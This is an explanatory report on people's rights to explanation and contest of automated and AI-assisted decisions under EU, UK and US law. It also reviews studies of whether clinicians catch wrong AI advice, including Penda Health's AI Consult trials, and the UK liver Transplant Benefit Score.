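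The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data processed by any computer program, from a simple points table to a neural network. Article 15 lets people obtain a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, normally within a month, even if a human made every decision. The woman with the incomplete referral form could use it to see the empty box, and Article 16 would let her have the missing fact added. A month is shorter than the four-month queue but longer than the two weeks within which she should have seen the specialist.

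Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents or if a law authorises it. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises these decisions must contain suitable safeguards. Decisions based on health data need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. For all decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

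The word "solely" causes most of the difficulty. The clinic could reply that a nurse made the booking, so Article 22 doesn't apply.

### When a score counts as the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union limited the defence that a company only supplies information and its client makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant had a poor score.

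The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. If it had ruled otherwise, the agency would not have had to explain the score to the woman, and the bank could not explain it.

This matters for any public agency that buys scores from a supplier. If a benefits office stops payments whenever a company's fraud score is high, the company may have made the decision in the legal sense, even though an official signed the letter. The clinic runs its own software, so a dispute there would be about whether the nurse had a real part in the decision. Guidelines from European data protection authorities require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The nurse had both, but with forty referrals to book, she may not have had time to review each one properly.

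The Court set no percentage for "strongly". Suppose the nurses follow the software in 98 of 100 cases. They may be approving whatever it recommends, or reading every letter and agreeing. To find out, a court would need to know how long they spend on each case and what they do when the letter contradicts the score. The clinic may have records of this, but the patient doesn't, so she will find it hard to show that Article 22 applies.

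In February 2025 the Court explained what people should receive once it does apply. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

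The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation can leave a mistake in the record hidden, as the letter about one more fall did. The Court wants the information to help people exercise their right to contest the decision, which is a good argument for sending them the recorded data as well.

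### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority imposed the largest recent penalty under Article 22, fining Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. Uber had suspended drivers its software flagged for suspected fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, the Dutch authority treated these as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention".

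Uber disputes this. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) reports that the company has appealed. Uber also argues that the fine is disproportionate. It says 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. That figure leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud, and the authority has not published a total.

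Even if the fine survives the appeal, it won't settle how much a human has to do, because the authority found that no human did anything. The case does show that people can pursue individual rights together, since a French human rights association, La Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. But the fine came six years after the 2020 complaint, and it doesn't compensate the drivers, who would have to claim damages separately.

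### Which tools does the AI Act reach?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems that advise human decision-makers. Under Article 86, a person can demand an explanation when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right, so it matters most when a human makes the decision with a system's advice.

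A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Article 86 covers only the systems listed in Annex III, except those under point 2, on critical infrastructure. Its coverage of clinical and environmental tools is therefore uneven.

| Tool | Position under the AI Act | Explanation under Article 86? |
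|---|---|---|
| Reads X-rays for a radiologist | Medical device, not in Annex III | No |
| Ranks patients in an emergency department | Annex III, emergency triage | Yes |
| Advises who qualifies for a publicly funded home visit | Annex III, access to public services | Probably |
| Ranks ordinary referrals to a specialist | Not emergency triage, and arguably about timing rather than eligibility | Uncertain |
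| Guards a water supply against contamination | Annex III, critical infrastructure | No |
| Schedules a water company's pumps to save energy | Not high-risk | No |
| Ranks districts by pollution | Not in Annex III | No |

Emergency triage tools are listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, so patients have the right to an explanation even when the tool is also a medical device. Software that reads X-rays is not listed there, so a patient whose X-ray it misreads has no such right, although the mistake could be just as serious.

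The table assumes each tool is an AI system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition, under which an AI system "infers" how to produce its output. A recital excludes software that only follows rules written by people. If the clinic's managers chose the points and the cut-off themselves, their points table probably falls outside the Act, but a neural network doing the same job could be covered.

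Article 86 also entitles people only to an explanation, not to have the decision reconsidered. Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a national supervisory authority about a suspected breach of the Act, whether or not they are affected. A residents' association could therefore complain about a water company's safety system even though its members can't demand an explanation. The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision, but Article 85 doesn't entitle the residents to any particular remedy.

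### When does Article 86 start?

The European Union has postponed only part of its AI Act, which leaves some doubt about what the law already requires. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. This moved the main rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Articles 85 and 86 are in another chapter. The amended timetable, set out in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date and doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions.

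Article 86 formally applies already, but on the natural reading nobody can use it until December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is in Section 1, which has been postponed. A patient might still argue that Annex III already lists her hospital's triage tool, and that the legislature would have postponed Article 86 expressly if it had meant to.

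The hospital may still lack the information it needs to answer her. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide written before the postponement, points out that the hospital must answer her using information from the supplier's instructions. The supplier's duty to provide those instructions does not apply until the postponed part of the law takes effect. An agency planning a new tool should treat December 2027 as the latest sensible date and ask for the information in its contract now.

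Some tools may be exempt for longer. The Omnibus confirms that a system lawfully on the market before the relevant date can stay there without new obligations while its design remains unchanged. A supplier could therefore have a reason not to improve a triage model, because a significant design change would trigger the new obligations. The Act gives public authorities until August 2030 to bring their older systems into line.

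### Britain, Colorado and California

Three newer sets of rules differ mainly in what they do when a human takes part in the decision.

| | United Kingdom | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Senate Bill 26-189 | Regulations under the state's consumer privacy law |
| When it starts | In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for businesses already using such tools |
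| Does it cover advice to a human? | Only if the human's involvement isn't meaningful | Yes, if the advice affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor | Only if the output replaces human involvement |
| What people get | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest | Notice, a description within 30 days, correction of data and sometimes human review | Notice, access to information about the logic, and an opt-out or a human appeal |

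Mills & Reeve describe the British rules as more permissive than the EU's, because an organisation can now rely on its own legitimate interests to justify many automated decisions, provided it offers the safeguards in the table. Decisions based on health data are still more tightly restricted. The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings came after Brexit and don't bind British courts, so a British patient can't assume a court will apply the test of whether someone "draws strongly" on a score.

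The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) fits decision support better. It replaced the state's earlier AI Act, which Colorado never enforced, and it covers any technology that computes a score, ranking or recommendation from personal data to guide a decision about someone. This would include many plain statistical scores, but not a spreadsheet that needs human analysis and uses no machine learning. The law defines "meaningful human review" in unusually concrete terms. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. The review by the nurse who glanced at the points and ignored the letter would not meet this definition.

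But the organisation only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable". People can correct false data, but not a score or a prediction. They can't sue under the act, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the organisation 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature budgeted $46,190 and two-fifths of a full-time post for the work in the first year. A lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay the act's start, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

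The largest gap is in health care. The act covers decisions about health services, but exempts most hospitals, clinics and health insurers in the state because federal health privacy law already applies to them. They only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, with more detail when software helps decide who gets financial assistance. The exemption doesn't cover jobs, so a nurse rejected for a job at a Colorado hospital could ask for a human to review the software's part in the decision. A patient has no such right under the act when similar software puts them at the back of the queue.

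Unlike the other two, California's regulations usually require a business to let people opt out before it uses software in place of a human for a significant decision. The business can instead offer a case-level challenge, in which people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. Morrison Foerster (2026), another law firm, notes that California and Colorado both require a conspicuous notice at the outset, while Colorado's other rights come after an adverse result. California's rules apply to larger businesses, not to public agencies, and don't cover a business that keeps a human properly involved.

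### A right to review that belongs to the clinician

American medical device law also includes a test of whether someone can examine the reasons for advice, but that person is a health professional. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, and it must advise a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

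The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of several options. The revised guidance lets such software avoid device regulation in practice if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA still expects developers to describe in plain language the data and logic behind the advice. It also doubts that a clinician can review the reasons properly when a decision is urgent.

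A patient gains only indirectly from this. Nobody has to show her the description, and the test depends on what the software is designed to let a clinician do, not on whether the clinician has time to do it. Software that advises patients directly can't use the exemption, so its developer faces device regulation. The developer of a clinician-facing tool may only need to explain the tool to clinicians.

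### Environmental rights that belong to the public

Nearly all these rights apply to people whom a system has scored or judged. They can ask about their own data or result, but they have no right to a say in where the cut-off is set. People who live downwind of a factory may have no data in the system and no decision addressed to them, even though a regulator's model affects the air they breathe.

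The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives the public rights in environmental decisions. It binds the EU, the UK and most other European countries, but not the United States or Australia. Suppose an environmental agency uses an air pollution model to decide whether a large chemical works should get a permit. Under Article 4, anyone can request environmental information without giving a reason, including the analyses and assumptions used in environmental decisions. Article 6 lets the public concerned take part early, "when all options are open", and the agency must take due account of what they say and publish its reasons. Article 9 lets people with a sufficient interest challenge the decision's legality before a court or similar body. Environmental organisations that meet national requirements are treated as having one. The procedure must not be prohibitively expensive.

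These rights fill part of the gap the AI Act leaves for water supplies. Residents who can't get an explanation under Article 86 could still ask a public authority for the contamination readings and the assumptions behind its safety limits. They could also question a model's assumptions for a whole district, which is much closer to a rule-level challenge than anything in the GDPR.

The Convention has limits, partly because its drafters weren't thinking about software. Article 6 concerns permits for listed kinds of activity, so if the agency uses its model only to choose which factories to inspect next month, residents may have no right to take part in designing it. An authority can also refuse information to protect commercial secrets, though it must interpret this exception narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure. A supplier might accept that residents can see a model's assumptions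 but still refuse to release its code. The requirement to take "due account" of residents' evidence doesn't give them a vote, so an agency that considers the evidence and gives lawful reasons can still grant the permit.

### From legal text to a working procedure

Even where a right exists, someone has to put it into practice with a letter, a deadline and a person who answers the phone. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts in AI regulation and design about how explainability and contestability are connected. The experts sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest a decision. They then considered a real case, the software that France's family benefits agency uses to detect possible fraud, from the positions of a fictional claimant and the agency.

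The experts also distinguished justifying a system's rules and use from explaining how it works. This distinction shows a weakness in Article 86, which requires an explanation of the "main elements" of a decision but doesn't clearly require the reasons for choosing the rule.

The experts also distinguished courts from other channels, such as mediation or an ombudsman. Most knew the legal routes well and the others poorly. Some hadn't heard the term "contestability" and spoke of redress instead. Schmude and colleagues conclude that public institutions should make non-judicial channels available, combine oversight by regulators with direct challenges by the people affected, and open early design choices to public deliberation. The sample was small and came partly from the researchers' own networks, and one of the researchers, Alfrink, had already argued for contestability by design. The recommendations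 therefore reflect an informed position more than a test of what works. Still, the experts' unfamiliarity with channels outside the courts helps explain why the laws contain so little about them.

One expert warned that an institution that provided explanations and appeals properly would be "submerged by requests". Another thought collective action, such as class actions, was a better way to contest patterns across many decisions, though the participants considered it insufficiently explored in EU law. They also said more explanation would achieve little in some cases, such as when an agency has built a system to punish people or when a system draws its cases disproportionately from vulnerable groups. A claimant selected by such a system might win her appeal and be investigated again the following year because the rule that selected her hasn't changed.

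## Do explanations help clinicians and health workers catch wrong advice?

Colorado's definition of meaningful review and the FDA's conditions for clinical software both rely on a professional who can see the relevant information and will notice when the software is wrong. Patients rely on that professional too. *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Richardson, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports on 15 focus groups with 87 people. Participants wanted to be able to dispute an AI recommendation, correct it if they thought it was wrong, and opt out of AI if they felt strongly. They were uncomfortable depending on a recommendation if they couldn't judge the reasons for it themselves. One participant had found procedures in their medical record that never took place, and doubted that software should learn from such records.

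The participants also expected their clinicians to protect them from the software's mistakes. One said, "The AI is not responsible; that's just a tool." The groups met in 2019 and early 2020, before chatbots became common, and no participant reported any experience of AI in their own care, so their answers describe what they hoped for. Nearly all were white and almost half had worked in health care. A less privileged group might have trusted clinicians less.

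If the clinician can't recognise bad advice, the patient loses this protection and may never learn that there was anything to dispute.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. Suppose a doctor correctly reads an X-ray as clear, but the software reports a high probability of pneumonia. She looks again, decides she must have missed something and prescribes antibiotics. The hospital could truthfully tell the patient that a doctor made the decision, but her review did not correct the software's mistake.

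Even careful clinicians can miss wrong advice. In *Transforming clinical reasoning*, a review of research on how clinicians think, Greengrass (2026) puts working memory's capacity at four or five items, which fade after 10 to 20 seconds unless rehearsed. Clinicians lose them sooner when interrupted. To check advice, a clinician has to keep in mind at once the patient's symptoms, her own diagnosis and the software's reasons. Greengrass is optimistic that AI can relieve these limits, but notes that misleading suggestions add to the mental load because clinicians must verify or override them.

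An explanation is supposed to make AI advice easier to check, which means helping clinicians reject wrong advice without also making them reject correct advice.

### The 2023 experiment with biased software

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without AI and six with predictions from an image-reading model, which was reasonably accurate in three of the six and deliberately biased in the other three. The researchers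 randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation with each prediction and 231 to see only the prediction.

The explanation was a heatmap, a coloured layer over the X-ray that marks the areas the model used most. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much that figure changed with AI.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
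|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, no explanation | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Accurate model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the accurate model raised it, and the heatmaps did not significantly reduce that loss. On these averages, advice with heatmaps would lower accuracy overall once the model was biased for about a third of patients. One of the study's authors gives the example of a model trained on data in which doctors underdiagnosed heart failure in women. In a hospital where half the patients are women, such a model could easily be biased for more than a third of patients.

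The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which researchers had trained to estimate age but presented as predicting pneumonia. It therefore gave patients aged 80 or older a high probability of the disease. Its heatmap highlighted the bones, because bone density changes with age. To catch the error, a clinician had to notice that the colours lay outside the lungs, realise that the prediction depended on age, and conclude that it was weak evidence of infection. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. A sentence such as "this score rises with the patient's age" might have been easier to act on, but the study tested only heatmaps.

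The heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of lost accuracy, but the margin of error ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so they could have removed more than half of the harm or slightly increased it. Another limitation is that the clinicians worked from written cases and couldn't examine the patient or order another test. Still, a regulator can't assume from this study that a clinician who sees a heatmap will spot a biased model.

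### Do later studies change the picture?

More recent research on medical images has had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it covered, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with both a prediction and a heatmap-like explanation. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the explanation raised it to 88.5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

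Two others among the eight are more favourable to explanations, but they measured people's opinions. In an experiment with 118 people who weren't clinicians, counterfactual explanations did better than two other kinds on understanding, trust and satisfaction. In a survey, 97 clinicians rated heatmaps highly for clarity and trust. Higher trust helps only when the advice is right, and the clinicians who followed the biased pneumonia model needed to trust it less.

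The choice of test cases can also make explanations look better than they are. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only cases in which the advice was correct, as its authors acknowledge. A participant who followed every recommendation without reading the explanation would have had a perfect score. Such a test can show that explanations persuade people to accept correct advice, but the same persuasion could be harmful when the advice is wrong.

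Language models explain their advice in ordinary sentences, so clinicians don't have to work out why certain bones were highlighted on an image. The largest tests of such a tool in daily care took place in Nairobi.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year supervised internship and works without a doctor in the room. Penda first gave its clinicians a language model they could consult by clicking a button. The clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often disregarded correct advice.

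In January 2025 Penda introduced AI Consult, a new version of the tool that runs automatically. When a clinician finishes a section of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, OpenAI's GPT-4o model checks everything entered so far. A green tick means it found no problem. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert covers the screen until the clinician acknowledges it. Yellow and red alerts include a reason and a suggested action, and the clinician can then change the plan or keep it.

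*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had an AI decision support tool with 49 who didn't. The paper's headline total is 39,849 visits, but the two groups in its table add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had used AI, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

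AI Consult prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. The published figures imply that the doctors still found a treatment error in roughly half the visits with the tool. The doctors agreed only moderately with each other about what counted as an error.

OpenAI paid for this study, helped to analyse and report it, and selected the doctors who rated the notes. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and most of the others worked for Penda, which built the tool. The raters were not told which group each visit belonged to, which protects against one kind of bias, but an independent test was still necessary.

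### Ignored alerts and reassuring ticks

At first the clinicians often left the red alerts unresolved. In 35–40% of visits, the last check on at least one part of the record was still red. The rate was about the same among clinicians without the tool, for whom the software recorded alerts but didn't display them. Penda then appointed respected colleagues to coach the others and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20% among those with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Clinicians also triggered fewer red alerts in the first place, which suggests they were learning from the alerts.

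Over the same period, the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month, which could be due to chance, to 13% afterwards. The coaching probably helped, but Penda had also made the software faster and rewritten its instructions, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the coaching.

An unresolved alert doesn't always mean the clinician made a mistake. One clinician complained that the tool flagged injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. A clinician who rightly ignores this alert gets the same mark against her as one who never read it. Managers who reward staff for clearing red alerts may teach them to obey the software, which would make automation bias worse.

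The green tick carries a different risk. Where the last check on treatment was green, the doctors still found a treatment error in 34% of visits, compared with 68% where it was red. The colours are informative, but a clinician who relied on the green tick would miss many errors. Better explanations can't solve this, because when the tick is green there is no warning to explain. Korom and colleagues describe three reports of actual or possible harm in which the tool failed to suggest a safer course. One concerned a medicine that women shouldn't take in the first three months of pregnancy.

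### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later trial of AI Consult in all 16 clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 of the officers' patients between April and July 2025. Their main measure was how many treatments failed within 14 days, for example because the patient came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care.

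Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is adjusted for differences between clinicians and between clinics, and the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, and one of them told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

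The notes did improve. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. This supports the earlier study's findings, and OpenAI was less involved this time. It had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial, which the Gates Foundation paid for. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

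The same panel examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It considered 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. It also judged how the clinicians had responded.

| What the clinician did | Number of alerts | Responses the panel considered justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 |
| Followed it in part | 573 | 86 |
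| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 |

Clinicians in this trial therefore left good advice unused more often than they followed bad advice, whereas the 2023 experiment would suggest the opposite. One reason may be that the American clinicians saw the model's prediction before they gave their diagnosis, while AI Consult comments on what the clinician has already written. By then she has formed her own view and has to decide whether to change it.

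The panel in the trial approved only 18 outright rejections, so clinicians rightly rejected at most 18 of the 42 poor suggestions, although they may have used the sensible part of some others. The panel may also have misjudged some cases, because doctors who review a case afterwards can miss a reason the clinician never wrote down, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test.

The two Nairobi studies show that a language model can help clinicians correct some of their own errors. Neither study compared alerts that included reasons with alerts that didn't, and neither deliberately inserted wrong advice, so they don't overturn the finding that explanations gave little protection against the model's errors.

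### What the patients could see

Patients learned during the trial's consent process that an AI tool would assist clinicians, but they didn't know whether their own clinician had it and never saw its alerts. The tool therefore gave them no new way to dispute their treatment. For example, a mother wouldn't know if her child went home despite a red alert. Patients who completed a satisfaction survey were equally satisfied in both groups.

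A clinic can't expect patients to discover these errors from the results alone, so it will miss them if it waits for complaints. In the 2025 study, patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Some may have been pleased to get the medicine they wanted.

Records of alerts could help a family that complains, if they are detailed enough. Early in the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. Penda wasn't yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged alerts, and the alerts didn't always appear, so nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen them.

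### What makes wrong advice easier to catch?

Clinicians need time to check advice while they can still change the decision. Penda first considered running its checks when a patient left the consulting room for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back, so Penda ran the checks earlier. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. For a clinician with 30 patients a day, that would add more than an hour and a half. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time may be avoidable. But a clinic that introduces such a tool without leaving time to use it risks the kind of quick glance that put the woman with weight loss in the ordinary queue.

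Training should also teach people to disagree with the tool as well as to use it. Penda's coaches showed staff cases where a colleague had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care. They could add cases where the alert was wrong, and ask clinicians to give a short reason whenever they keep a plan the tool has flagged. The quality team could then separate careless refusals from sound ones and fix faulty alerts, such as the one about injections, for everybody. The Nairobi studies didn't test this, but it would address the weakness in Penda's measure.

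A warning should be based on something the clinician can check without the software. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. If the alert had been wrong, the stethoscope exam would probably have shown that too. The American heatmaps also showed what the model had used, but a clinician couldn't test at the bedside whether bone density was linked to pneumonia.

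Professionals in Britain asked for the same sort of information. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports on workshops with 31 people, including pathologists, software developers and patient representatives, about AI that examines cells from the gullet for early signs of cancer. The health professionals wanted to know why the software had flagged particular areas of a slide, but didn't ask for a detailed account of the software itself. One participant suggested that the report should also give a confidence level and options for next steps.

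An independent check is the strongest safeguard because it doesn't depend on one person resisting a suggestion they have already seen. A second clinician could read a sample of cases without the software's output, including cases with a green tick. Hospitals would have to preserve the skills this requires. The pathologists in the British workshops said that juniors learn by looking at whole slides, and will get less practice if AI handles the simple cases and marks the important areas in the rest. Some participants objected that an overstretched health service can't involve a human in everything, and that failing to use AI also harms patients. This is a good reason to check a sample and the riskiest cases rather than every result.

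Patients can help catch wrong advice if the clinic gives them a short note with the facts the tool used, its warning and the clinician's response. A patient could then point out that she is pregnant or that a test in her record never took place. Workshop participants thought that transparency matters most after an error, when a patient may want a second opinion or redress, and that people with long-term illnesses would be especially likely to question a decision. A doctor giving a second opinion should examine the patient before looking at the software's recommendation.

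## Can patients change the formula that ranks them?

Liver patients in the United Kingdom and some of their doctors have challenged the score that decides who gets the first offer of a donated liver. They are disputing a rule, whereas a patient who points out that a test in her record never took place is disputing a single case. The score is a statistical formula that involves no modern AI, but few patients could work it out themselves.

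### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

Until 2018, a donated liver usually went first to a transplant centre in the donor's part of the country, and doctors there chose among their own patients, generally favouring the sickest. On 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme for livers from brain-dead donors. For most adults whose need isn't an emergency, a computer now compares everyone suitable on the national waiting list and offers the liver to the person with the highest Transplant Benefit Score. According to *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHSBT's slides for hospital staff, the score combines 21 facts about the patient, including age, diagnosis, blood tests and the size of any tumour, with 7 about the donor, including age, weight for height and diabetes.

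Two statistical models turn these facts into predictions. One estimates how likely the patient is to be alive at each moment without a transplant, and the other estimates the same with this particular liver. The score is the area between the two curves over five years:

TBS = ∫₀⁵ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt

where S₁(t) is the predicted chance of being alive after *t* years with the liver and S₀(t) is the chance without one. NHSBT's scores are roughly the number of days a patient gains, so they can't exceed 1,826, the number of days in five years.

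The score allocates only some livers. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports that it placed 68% of livers from brain-dead donors in the scheme's first two years. Emergency patients come first. A lottery then sends about one in ten of the remaining livers to people with certain rarer conditions, who are ranked by waiting time. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to a nearby centre, where doctors still choose the patient. These livers carry about twice the risk of failure, and they accounted for only about a quarter of liver transplants from deceased donors between March 2018 and September 2025.

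Doctors have little room to depart from the ranking. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a centre can accept a named offer only for the person named. A surgeon can turn a liver down if it seems wrong for that patient, but can't give it to another patient on the ward who seems to need it more.

### Five years or twenty?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a liver would suit both a man of 64 and a woman of 32. Without a transplant, he would live about a year on average and she would live two and a half, which correspond to constant death rates of 1.0 and 0.4 per year. With the liver, his rate would be 0.06 and hers 0.02. At a constant death rate *r*, a person lives an average of (1 − e^(−rT)) / r years within the next *T* years.

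| Period counted | Patient | Years with the liver | Years without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Man, 64 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 5 years | Woman, 32 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 20 years | Man, 64 | 11.6 | 1.0 | 10.6 |
| 20 years | Woman, 32 | 16.5 | 2.5 | 14.0 |

The man gains more over five years, so he gets the liver. Over twenty years the woman gains more, because she would probably be alive in the later years and he would not. Only the period has changed, and neither patient could have changed the result by correcting a record.

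A sensible defence of the five-year rule is that the woman will probably still be alive when the next suitable liver arrives, and the man probably won't. But other patients like him will have joined the list by then, and time spent waiting doesn't raise most people's scores. She could keep being ranked below them until she is as ill as he was. The formula compares a transplant now with never having one, but her real alternative is a later transplant, which may never come.

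There was also a practical reason for stopping at five years. The original models used patients who joined the list or had transplants between 2006 and 2012, so nobody could observe their twenty-year outcomes. A twenty-year score would need records from people who had transplants when medical care was older. It would also move the man down the list, and he might reasonably object to dying because of what could happen in 2045.

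### What the scheme achieved

Before choosing the formula, NHSBT's statisticians simulated how four rules would have distributed the livers from 629 donors in 2013. There were 1,287 patient registrations that year.

| Rule | Died or became too ill for a transplant | Expected years of life, all patients |
|---|---|---|
| Existing arrangements | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need: shortest predicted survival without a transplant | 48 | 5,187 |
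| Utility: longest predicted survival after a transplant | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit: greatest difference between the two | 48 | 5,262 |

On these figures, ranking by benefit would prevent 45 deaths or removals a year, about the number NHS Blood and Transplant told hospital staff to expect. But ranking by need would prevent just as many. Ranking by benefit added 75 years of life shared among everyone who joined the list, or about three weeks each. This small gain weakens the case for keeping the score as it is, because benefit is the part that makes the formula hardest to explain.

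Allen and colleagues found that fewer people died on the waiting list in the first two years after the launch than before it, and that survival counted from joining the list improved. Survival after a transplant did not get worse. Several of the evaluators had also helped to develop the scheme. Their evaluation compared the periods before and after the launch, so it can't separate the effect of the formula from other changes in transplantation.

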